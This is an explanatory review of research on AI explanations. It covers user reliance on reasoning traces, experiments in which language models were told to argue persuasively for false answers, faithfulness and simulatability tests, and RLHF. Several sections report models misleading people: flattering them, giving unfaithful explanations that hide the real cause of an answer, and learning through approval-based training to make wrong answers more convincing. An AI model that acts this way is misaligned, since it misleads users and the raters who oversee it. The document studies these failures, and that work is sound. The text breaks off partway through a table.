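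People also accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. Their impressions were somewhat informative. Working back from the published percentages, about 56% of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful were wrong, compared with 45% of those whose traces they found helpful. But that small difference hardly justifies such a large change in how often people accepted the answer.

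Two-sided explanations may make people who already know the subject less accurate. Participants who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation, but only 62% with arguments for and against. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem did better with both sides (57%) or a trace (59%) than with no explanation (47%). These figures are rough, because the study divided about 1,000 judgements into 15 subgroups.

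A model can always produce objections to an answer if instructed to. For one correct answer to a calculus problem, the objections were mostly mistakes someone might have made, such as forgetting to halve a result. A careful reader may notice that none of them identifies an actual error and accept the answer with more confidence, but a less careful reader may think a settled question is in dispute.

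### What people like and what helps them check

People's preferences are a poor guide to choosing a format for AI explanations. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people a model's reasoning in six formats, including a plain step-by-step trace, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem broken into smaller ones. They used only problems that the model had answered correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the explanations. Participants preferred the plans and the smaller problems, but were better at finding the error in the plain traces. With the formats they preferred, they also flagged sound reasoning as wrong more often, and they had high trust in the explanations but little willingness to check them.

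Plain traces also cause problems when they are long. People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that traces were repetitive, and they lost track of the reasoning when the model corrected itself or jumped ahead. Some stopped checking the reasoning itself and instead searched the web or relied on what they already knew. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, since a source lets people check a claim without depending on the model's explanation.

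In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) propose that people treat a model's explanations as arguments to weigh rather than as reports of how it reached its answer. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. An argument can be good whether or not it produced the answer, so this approach avoids part of the problem of faithfulness.

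The proposal suits some questions better than others. A doctor deciding whether a tumour is malignant needs good evidence, wherever it came from. A person who has been refused a loan may need to know what caused the refusal, which a good argument for refusing it would not tell them. The doctor also has the training to weigh the arguments, while many people consult a chatbot because they lack such training. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so they see usefulness as an addition to faithfulness rather than a replacement for it.

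### Advisers with a track record

In a conversation, people can object to an explanation, and over several conversations they might learn whether the adviser is usually right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be at the same size.

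Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, true or false. The participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

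In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, which they had been very unsure about, the adviser persuaded 95% of them if it had been right all four times before, 80% if it had been right twice and 61% if it had always been wrong. A second experiment with 128 students was the same, except that nobody revealed the correct answers. The figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the adviser's record made no difference when students had no outside way to learn it.

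The average confidence of students in the first experiment also rose from 21% to 76% during their last conversation, while the proportion who were correct went from 51% to 47%. The adviser argued for the right answer in about half of these conversations, so we would expect this result if it persuaded people about equally well of true and false answers.

The third experiment randomly assigned whether each of 420 students learned the correct answers. It also made persuasion harder by ending with the question each student had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Half the students had conversations, while the others saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

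| Form of advice | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, correct answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, correct answers not revealed | 19% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% is not significant (p = .351), so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad adviser. The difference between 67% and 21% is significant, and Jones and colleagues take it as evidence that people can adjust their reliance when they learn the truth. But everyone counted in the 67% had given up a right answer, so the adviser most often misled the students who had the best reason to trust it.

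They had just seen the adviser get all four answers right, which is a sensible reason to follow its advice. People's own confidence was also unreliable, since about 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. But a good track record makes a later falsehood from the same adviser more effective.

### Why the figures are 61% in one place and 21% in another

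Jones and colleagues stress in their discussion that people still followed an adviser 61% of the time after it had been wrong four times in a row. That was in the first experiment; in the third, the figure was 21%. People learned the correct answers in both experiments. The main difference is that they were unsure about the last question in the first experiment but almost certain of their answer in the third.

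Someone torn between two answers might switch after any conversation. To allow for this, the researchers assumed that a person with confidence *c*, from 0 to 1, would switch by chance with probability (1 − c)/2. By this formula, about 40% of people would have switched by chance in the first experiment and 3% in the third. With the unreliable adviser, the switching rate was about 20 percentage points higher than this estimate in both experiments, though only the first result was statistically significant. If the assumption holds, this suggests that the adviser had a similar effect on two groups that differed greatly in how likely they were to switch anyway.

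The first experiment also found that students could distrust the adviser and still rely on it. Students who had seen it fail every time gave it an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most of them still followed its advice on the last question. They thought its wrong advice was about as likely to come from honest mistakes as from someone telling it to mislead them.

### What the conversation added

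Hints contain no reasons, so comparing them with conversations shows what the reasons and the discussion contributed. The most useful figures come from the earlier conversations in the third experiment, among students who disagreed with the adviser and did not learn the correct answers. In conversation, the adviser persuaded these students 81% of the time when its answer was true and 48% when it was false. With hints, it persuaded them 25% and 32% of the time, respectively.

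Talking made the adviser more persuasive in both cases, but much more so when it was right, as one would hope from an informative explanation. However, each adviser was either always right or always wrong at this stage, so students may have been responding partly to an impression of the adviser formed over several conversations. In the first conversation of this experiment, before they could have formed one, the figures were 65% and 59%, not a significant difference. The second experiment did find a large difference in first conversations.

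When Jones and colleagues combined all four experiments, the advantage of arguing for the truth depended on how confident people were beforehand. The model was only about 1 point more persuasive with a true answer than a false one when people were 50% confident, but about 17 points more persuasive when they were 90% confident. People who know little about a subject have less to compare an adviser's argument with, and they are often the people who ask an AI for advice.

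The advantage may also depend on how often the model concedes. In the first three experiments, the researchers used GPT-4.5, which sometimes conceded when it had to defend a false answer. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. In the fourth experiment, they used GPT-5, which didn't concede once in 702 conversations. They had removed some of the hardest answers to defend, including the sourdough one, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes conceded on the remaining questions too.

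Models that flattered people in their opening message were also more likely to win them over, even after accounting for how much the person disagreed at the start. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. Still, the link is a reason to be cautious about treating every change of mind in these conversations as a response to the argument.

### Human advisers

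In the fourth experiment, some advisers were other participants, recruited online like the people they advised. Across all conversations, people ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was a language model and 65% of the time when the adviser was a person. These totals include conversations in which the adviser supported what the person being advised already thought. When the two disagreed in their first conversation, the figures were 83% and 50%.

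A good track record helped the model much more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, the model persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference. Human advisers may have gained less from a good record because they explained right answers badly. Even when defending the true answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, compared with 5% for the model.

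The human advisers were not experts, and the researchers randomly assigned the answers they defended, so the comparison is weak evidence about physics teachers. The advisers were much better at defending true answers (65%) than false ones (33%). The model's advantage with true answers was smaller (78% against 63%) and not quite significant (p = .060). The difference between the human and model advantages was not significant either, but if the pattern holds, being convinced by a model is weaker evidence that an answer is true than being convinced by a person.

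None of the experiments paid participants for correct answers, and each took place in a single session. The models also argued for answers they had been assigned, rather than for wrong answers they had produced by mistake. The results show how well a model can mislead people when instructed to, but they are weaker evidence of how often models mislead people in ordinary use.

### Changing political and conspiracy beliefs

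People may care less about billiard balls than about their political views, and studies of political persuasion usually find smaller effects. Jones and colleagues put typical changes at 5 to 15 percentage points, compared with up to 48 in their own experiments. They think the difference is partly because their adviser always disagreed with participants on the last question, which left plenty of room to change their minds.

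In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A language model then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

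In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (2025), Valdemar Danry and colleagues had nearly 1,200 people judge claims, including true and false news headlines, with the help of an AI. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and more than wrong verdicts without explanations. They were less convincing when the reasons didn't logically support the verdict, similar to what Kim and colleagues found for explanations that contradicted themselves.

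Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. But the training methods and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. People seem to respond to the amount of apparent evidence, and a model can supply more of it if its claims don't have to be accurate.

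More recent studies compare models with stronger human opponents. According to Jones and colleagues, *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2026) found that models were better than human persuaders at convincing people of both true and false statements. They also cite a 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, in which models were at least as good as expert debaters at changing political opinions, a weaker result than the title suggests. These studies leave little doubt that models can persuade, but whether people end up better informed depends on what the models tell them.

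### When persuasion is a benefit

An explanation can both inform and persuade, as when accurate evidence leads someone to give up a false belief. It would be strange to call this overreliance. On Mercier and Sperber's theory, this is much of what reasons are for, since they let listeners judge a claim without having to trust the speaker. The people in Costello's study had often held their beliefs for years. If a patient conversation with accurate facts changed their minds, they were probably better off than if the model had not challenged them.

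The strongest objection is that the benefit depended on the researchers telling the model to argue against conspiracy theories. Someone else could use the same ability to argue against vaccines. The participants could not easily have told the two uses apart, because the fact-checker, not the participants, established that the claims were true.

Accurate statements aren't always enough either, because a model could mislead people by leaving things out, as Alice could with Bob and the milk.

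Defenders of AI persuasion can reply that people face the same difficulty with newspapers and doctors, and don't conclude that nobody should try to convince them. People rely on sources they can check, other advisers who may disagree, and someone being held responsible for mistakes. An AI's persuasion is easier to defend when it comes with the same protections. They matter most for people who know little about the subject, because those people are least able to tell from the argument alone whether the adviser is right.

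## Whether explanations help people predict and work with an agent

Someone who understands how a colleague makes decisions can often predict what the colleague will do next. Researchers use this idea to test AI systems' explanations without asking whether people find them convincing. An observer predicts what a system will do in new cases, including ones where it makes a mistake, both with and without its explanations. The gain in simulatability is the observer's accuracy with explanations minus their accuracy without them.

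Suppose an observer predicts 20 of a bank's loan decisions and gets 11 right. After reading explanations of some other decisions, they get 15 of 20 right. The gain is 15/20 − 11/20 = 0.20. Some researchers divide the gain by the room for improvement, here 9/20 = 0.45, which gives about 0.44. A test this small gives only a rough estimate. If the two sets of predictions were independent, the standard error of the gain would be about 0.15.

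### When the explanation gives away the answer

An explanation can raise this score without teaching the observer anything. If the bank writes "we refused the loan because her income was too low", anyone asked to predict that decision can copy it from the explanation. Researchers call this leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that human-written explanations revealed the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

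They don't consider leakage a fault, since good explanations often state their conclusion, but they wanted to know what else an explanation contributes. They used a language model as the observer and counted an explanation as leaking if the model could work out the answer from the explanation alone. They measured the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averaged the two. If 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 40 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points, the ordinary gain is 35 points and the adjusted gain is 15.

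A simpler remedy is to ask about a different case from the one explained. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) did this with 32 students, who predicted how programs would classify film reviews and people's incomes. In one test, students studied 16 explained cases and then predicted new ones. The programs were wrong in half of the cases, so students could not do well just by classifying the cases correctly themselves. In another test, students saw an explained case and predicted what the program would do with an altered version. They made all their predictions once without explanations and again with them.

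Hase and Bansal tried five kinds of explanation. LIME, which lists the features that mattered most near a particular case and gives each a weight, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points. Another method, which shows a similar known case, raised accuracy on altered cases by almost 10 points. None of the other results was significant. The paper reports 20 comparisons, so one of the two successes could easily be luck. The margins of error were also wide enough that the study could have missed useful effects.

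The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed why the program "thought what it did". Their ratings did not predict whether they would get the altered case right. For film reviews, a rating one point higher was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points.

### From eagles to penguins

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, and these explanations often imply something about other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, its answer is correct, but its explanation led the reader to predict a different one.

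GPT-4 did something similar when asked whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca. It said yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it said no.

Chen and her co-authors had models write follow-up questions, then asked people what answer, if any, each explanation implied. On general-knowledge questions, people thought the explanations implied an answer to about 59% of the follow-ups. For those, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the implied answer 77% to 84% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. The study did not measure how well people would have predicted the answers without an explanation, so these figures don't show whether explanations improved prediction. More plausible explanations did not predict the models' answers any better (the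 correlation was about 0.01).

### People and models as observers

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without explanations. Its 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predicted the model's answer to a variation, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. They were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them.

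That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of the increase may have come from considering the question a second time, since the explanations always came in the second round.

Hong and Roth also used two language models as observers, and explanations helped these far more. They raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15, possibly because these observers could decline to guess. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations. This is worse than random guessing, which suggests that refusals counted as errors. An explanation could then raise the score just by getting the observer to answer. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched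 people's only about 60% of the time.

A model's gain is therefore weak evidence that people would gain, but it can still help compare kinds of explanation. Later that year, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) made such a comparison. Three small open models each answered a question about a passage, and GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, using 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows the range of gains across the three models.

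| What GPT-5-mini read | Gain in exactly correct predictions (points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| A fluent rewording of the most influential evidence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Chen and her co-authors found no clear advantage for step-by-step reasoning over post-hoc explanations, and neither did Hong and Roth in their first study. The result may differ in the new design because reasoning about one question can answer another about the same passage. In one example, the reasoning noted that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine. From this, GPT-5-mini could predict how the model would respond when asked when the office was founded. The reasoning also helped GPT-5-mini predict other models' answers. Reasoning from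 Llama, one of the three models, improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18, so most of the benefit seems to have come from information about the passage.

Models can also succeed as observers by doing the task themselves. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict how simpler programs would classify texts, for example by sorting biographies by profession. The programs were wrong in half of the cases. With no examples or explanations, the observers predicted over 70% of the classifications correctly on several datasets, so they must have made many of the same mistakes. Explanations usually improved their predictions only a little.

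Replacing labels such as "surgeon" with "Class 0", so that an observer needs the explanation to know what the label means, does not solve this. Poché and colleagues found that the best-scoring "explanation" under this design simply revealed the hidden names. They recommend including such an empty explanation in every test as a comparison, and using more cases where the program is wrong.

### Ordinary cases and unusual ones

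*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable recent evidence. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most tasks briefly described a person, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might leave. In these tasks, the second case in each pair came from the same real dataset as the first and differed from it in at most two features, such as the patient's age. Five other models predicted the answers.

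Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The benefit varied by subject, from 43% of the possible improvement for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' own explanations achieved 35.9% of the possible improvement, and the substitutes achieved 31.7%. In the other families, the gap was between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take the gap as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. It may be, but a sensible reason from another model still gave observers around nine-tenths of the benefit.

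Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) looked for stranger behaviour. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another model pick out unexpected responses and test what caused them. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The old names suggested a range that the code did not produce.

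Five observer models predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour, with and without explanations from the model that had behaved oddly. The explanations did not help, whether they came from Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Karvonen and colleagues then used the results of their experiments to train the models to give better explanations. The new explanations helped weaker observers but made stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

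The observers did no better with any of three tools that read a model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the main observer scored 0.814 on Gemma from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. The tools' output often included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one led to the other.

### Checking whether an explanation is faithful

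Nobody can look up the true reason for a language model's answer, so researchers usually change something in the question and see whether the answer changes. In the most common test, they add a hint, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model chooses B only when the hint is present, a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Karvonen and colleagues ran this test with the models' step-by-step thinking switched off. Among multiple-choice answers that a hint had changed, Qwen3-8B attributed 9% to the hint and the larger Qwen model 38%. When the hint was the user's opinion about who had behaved badly in a dispute, the figures were 1% and 0%. An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, attributed about 90% of the changed multiple-choice answers to the hint, but it also did so for about 40% of the answers the hint had not changed, so mentioning the hint more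 often does not by itself make an explanation more faithful.

Mayne and colleagues argue that such tests will become less useful because stronger models are less easily swayed by hints, and a model that ignores a hint has no influence to disclose. They prefer to measure faithfulness by how well an explanation helps predict the model's answers to related questions. Most of the models they tested were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and the researchers reached the same conclusion when they used this written reasoning in place of the explanations for users. However, giving a model more room to reason brought little further improvement.

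Their test also found that some explanations misled observers. For 6% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men again.

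Some predictions fail because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would achieve only 78% of the possible improvement. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that removing a comma can change a model's answer, so a researcher who edits a question may be measuring sensitivity to wording. Karvonen and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting 30 responses to each version of a question and excluding from their main results behaviour that seemed to change for no clear reason.

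They also gave examples with thinking switched on. They asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and in its reasoning it described the show as a big hit. But the show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. They picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often reasoning traces mislead.

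It does show how an unfaithful explanation can be useful for a while. Someone who believed the model liked famous shows would have predicted its choice correctly as long as *Phineas and Ferb* stayed at the top.

The same could happen with a bank's loan program that decides by postcode but gives applicants income as the reason. Suppose income and postcode point to the same decision for 90 of every 100 applicants. An observer who believes the explanation will predict those 90 decisions correctly. If they would otherwise have got 60 right, the false explanation has produced a gain of 0.30. But they will be wrong about the other 10, including well-paid applicants from poor areas, who have the most reason to ask what happened.

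This may be why Mayne's group and Karvonen's reached such different results. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the tasks. A model that gives ordinary medical reasons for a diagnosis will often act in line with them on similar patients, whether or not it used them. Such reasons are less help in predicting its decisions when the actual cause is a parameter name or a position in a list. Explanations can therefore predict well on average across ordinary cases but fail in the cases people most need to understand. To find those failures, researchers need test cases where the stated reason and the suspected real one lead to different decisions.

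### Correcting the other person's map

A robot's action can also look wrong because the person watching has different information. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticized earlier planning systems for explaining their plans only in terms of their own knowledge, describing this as a soliloquy. They proposed model reconciliation, in which the system compares its model of the task with the person's and suggests changes to the person's model. The explanation succeeds if the system's plan is also the best plan in the corrected model.

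Suppose a hospital robot has to carry medicine to a ward by one of three corridors. The north corridor is 20 metres long, the middle one 25 and the south one 40. A nurse thinks all three are open and is surprised to see the robot go south. The robot has four pieces of information that she lacks. Scaffolding blocks the north corridor, a door in the middle one is locked, the middle corridor's floor is too wet for the robot to cross, and the robot's battery is fuller than she thinks.

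| What the robot tells the nurse | Best route as she now sees it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | North |
| Scaffolding blocks the north corridor | Middle |
| The door in the middle corridor is locked | North |
| Scaffolding in the north, locked door in the middle | South |
| Scaffolding in the north, wet floor in the middle | South |

No single fact is enough, so the smallest explanation contains two. The robot leaves out the battery because it doesn't affect the route. The robot can find this explanation by trying each fact alone, then each pair, and so on. Four facts have only 16 combinations, but 20 have over a million, so a practical system needs a more efficient search.

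Two explanations in the table are equally short but may not be equally useful. If the nurse has a key to the locked door, she would probably rather hear about the door than the floor. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value theoretically equivalent corrections differently, which leaves open how a system should choose between them.

The nurse may only want to know why the robot didn't go north, in which case the scaffolding is a complete answer. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns this kind of question into an extra condition on the plan, such as "use the middle corridor", and the system plans again under that condition. The robot could then tell her that it can't reach the ward that way. Here the nurse chooses which alternative to compare, while reconciliation makes the robot's plan look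 best against all of them.

A robot can sometimes avoid explaining by doing what the person expects. If she expected it to take the north corridor, which was open, and the south one were only a metre shorter, going north might be better than surprising her. But to choose a plan or an explanation this way, the robot has to know what she believes, and it may guess wrong.

The robot may also be wrong about the building. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines explanation as updating the person's picture of the situation until the robot's plan is the best one in it. But if the nurse has just seen workers take the scaffolding away, the robot needs to update its own picture instead. A system that can only correct people could give her a consistent explanation for a pointless detour.

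### Doing the task together

The nurse has her own work to do, so an explanation that justifies the robot's route might not be the one that helps her most. If the robot mentions the locked door but not the wet floor, she may unlock the door and send a patient down a slippery corridor. The smallest explanation leaves her other mistaken beliefs in place, including some that affect what she does next.

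Chakraborti and colleagues evaluated how well their algorithms computed explanations, not whether explanations help a person and a robot get more done. Bansal and colleagues did measure joint performance and found that explanations did not significantly improve it.

Better prediction would not necessarily have changed that result. Bansal's participants could see what the system recommended, so they did not need to predict it. They needed to know when it was wrong, and people can learn to predict a system's answers, including its mistakes, without recognising which ones are mistakes. Predicting what an agent will do is more useful when people must act before they see it, as when a nurse decides whether to wait for the robot or fetch the medicine herself.

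Explanations also take time. Suppose the nurse needs 8 seconds to read one. Without explanations, she checks on the robot after one in ten surprising routes. Each check takes two minutes, so she spends an average of 12 seconds per surprising route. If explanations prevent all of those checks, they save her an average of 4 seconds per route. If she would have checked after only one route in twenty, reading them takes an average of 2 seconds longer than the checks would have. An experiment could compare teams that receive no explanations, the shortest explanations, or explanations that cover every relevant difference, and measure how long the whole job takes and how many deliveries go wrong. It should run for several shifts, because a nurse who learned about the scaffolding on Monday doesn't need to be told about it on Tuesday.

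## How listeners' feedback changes the explainer

Suppose the hospital robot tells the nurse that scaffolding blocks the north corridor, but she has just watched workers take it down. She can correct the robot, and its next route will be better. But if she can only give each explanation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the manufacturer trains the robot to earn more thumbs-up, the robot may learn either to choose better routes or to give more pleasing explanations of bad ones.

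### Correcting an email program's reasons

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents EluciDebug, a program that sorts messages into folders. In explanatory debugging, the program shows users its reasons for each decision, and users change the program by correcting those reasons.

EluciDebug used a simple statistical method called naive Bayes, which combines folder sizes with the evidence from each word. Suppose the hockey and baseball folders are the same size, and a message contains "Canadian" and "player". If "Canadian" is twice as common in hockey messages and "player" is equally common in both, the odds are 2 to 1 for hockey, or a 67% chance. If the baseball folder held twice as many messages as the hockey folder, the odds would be even.

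For each message, users saw the words that had affected the program's prediction, with stronger evidence in larger type, along with the folder sizes and the program's confidence. Another panel listed every word the program used, with a bar for each folder. Users could add words, remove them, or drag a bar to raise or lower a word's weight. Doubling the weight of "Canadian" would change the odds in the example to 4 to 1, or 80%. Arrows showed the effect of each change, and an undo button reversed the change.

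Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little programming experience 30 minutes to improve the program's sorting, starting from ten labelled messages. Forty people used the full program. The other 37 saw no explanations and could only tell the program which folder a message belonged in.

People who received explanations labelled an average of 47 messages, compared with 182 for those who didn't, and also added about 35 words and removed 8. Their programs sorted more accurately, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both messages put in the wrong folder and messages missing from the right one. But this comparison used the programs' original short word lists. When the researchers retrained the programs on every word in the labelled messages, the group without explanations scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. The retraining left out the corrections to individual words, so this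 result mostly reflects having four times as many labels. Correcting a program's reasons seems most useful when examples are scarce, as with a folder for a new project.

In the best-known result, people with explanations understood the program 52% better. They scored 15.8 out of 24, against 10.4, when asked why a similar program would sort each of 12 short messages as it did. However, only they had a list of the program's important words in front of them during this test. About three-quarters of the gap came from words with no obvious connection to the topic, where such a list helps most. Few people in either group realised that folder size mattered, although the explanation for every message had included this.

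The experiment also can't separate the benefit of seeing reasons from the benefit of being able to change them. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that explanations people couldn't correct would frustrate them. They could test this by adding a group that saw the explanations but couldn't edit them.

### The truth and the whole truth

Users can correct only the reasons they see, so it matters how much an explanation leaves out or simplifies. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished soundness from completeness. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers everything the system does. An explanation that gives one real reason out of ten is sound but incomplete, while one that replaces a complicated process with a simple rule is unsound.

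They tested these qualities with a music recommender. It found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs by combining 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as loudness and tempo. The soundest explanations described these trees, while the least sound replaced them with a single test on one feature. More complete explanations showed more of the similar listeners and how the whole process fitted together.

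Seventeen people each received one of four versions and said why they thought the system had chosen each song. People who received very sound and very complete explanations earned three of the four best scores for understanding. Those who received sound but incomplete explanations scored among the worst, apparently because they studied the trees closely and neglected the rest. People who received complete but unsound explanations thought them well worth the effort but gave the three lowest ratings for trust. One complained that loudness kept coming up in the explanation.

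Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. Their study had only four or five people per version, so the result is suggestive at most. It would also be a risky rule for a system that users are meant to correct. A user who sees only the loudness rule might try to fix a bad recommendation by changing loudness when the actual trees depended mainly on something else.

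### Correcting models that are harder to explain

In EluciDebug, the weight of a word was part of the calculation, so changing the weight changed the decision. A neural network has no such list of word weights to edit, so researchers have tried letting people mark the parts of an image the model should not have used, or edit general rules and concepts that describe its behaviour. If a spider classifier highlights the web behind the spider, for example, a user can mark the web as irrelevant, and further training can penalise the model for relying on it.

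This correction can fail if the highlighting is unfaithful, because training may change the highlighting while the model keeps using the web. Even if the correction works, the model may start relying on leaves instead, which the user also has to notice. Training the explanations directly is no safer, since Karvonen and colleagues got explanations that were confident but often wrong. To check whether a correction worked, a developer needs to test the model on new cases, such as spiders without webs and webs without spiders.

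### How approval trains a language model

Most people who use a chatbot never correct its reasons in this way. They may choose between two answers or click a thumbs-up, and developers can use those ratings to train the model. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it usually has these steps:

1. The developer trains a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then to imitate good answers written by people or other models.
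2. People compare pairs of the model's answers and say which they prefer.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences and gives any answer a score. In a common version, if people prefer one answer to another 60% of the time, its score should be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.
4. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

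These steps check whether an answer is true only through the judgement of the people who rated it. Suppose a model can explain its answers in two styles, a cautious style A and a fluent, confident style B.

| | Right | Approved by raters |
|---|---|---|
| Style A | 70% | 75% |
| Style B | 60% | 85% |

If the model starts by using each style half the time, 65% of its answers are right and raters approve 80%. Training on approval favours style B. Once the model uses only that style, approval is up to 85% and accuracy is down to 60%. A developer who looked only at the ratings would think the model had improved.

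Let *a* be the proportion of answers that are right, and *r* and *w* the proportions of right and wrong answers that raters accept. The proportion of all answers they accept is then a·r + (1 − a)·w. Training can increase it by making more answers right or by making wrong answers more convincing. Correcting a wrong answer adds r − w to the expected number of accepted answers. This gain is zero if raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

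Suppose the raters in the example approve every right answer. Out of every hundred answers in each style, they must then also approve 5 of style A's 30 wrong ones and 25 of style B's 40. Style A would get more approvals if better checking cut style B's 25 to fewer than 15, so the raters have to catch enough of the convincing mistakes, but not all of them.

### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

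*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real raters. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote short programs. The researchers trained both using ordinary methods, without telling them to mislead anyone. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after the training. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten.

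| Task and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after | Change in overall approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 |
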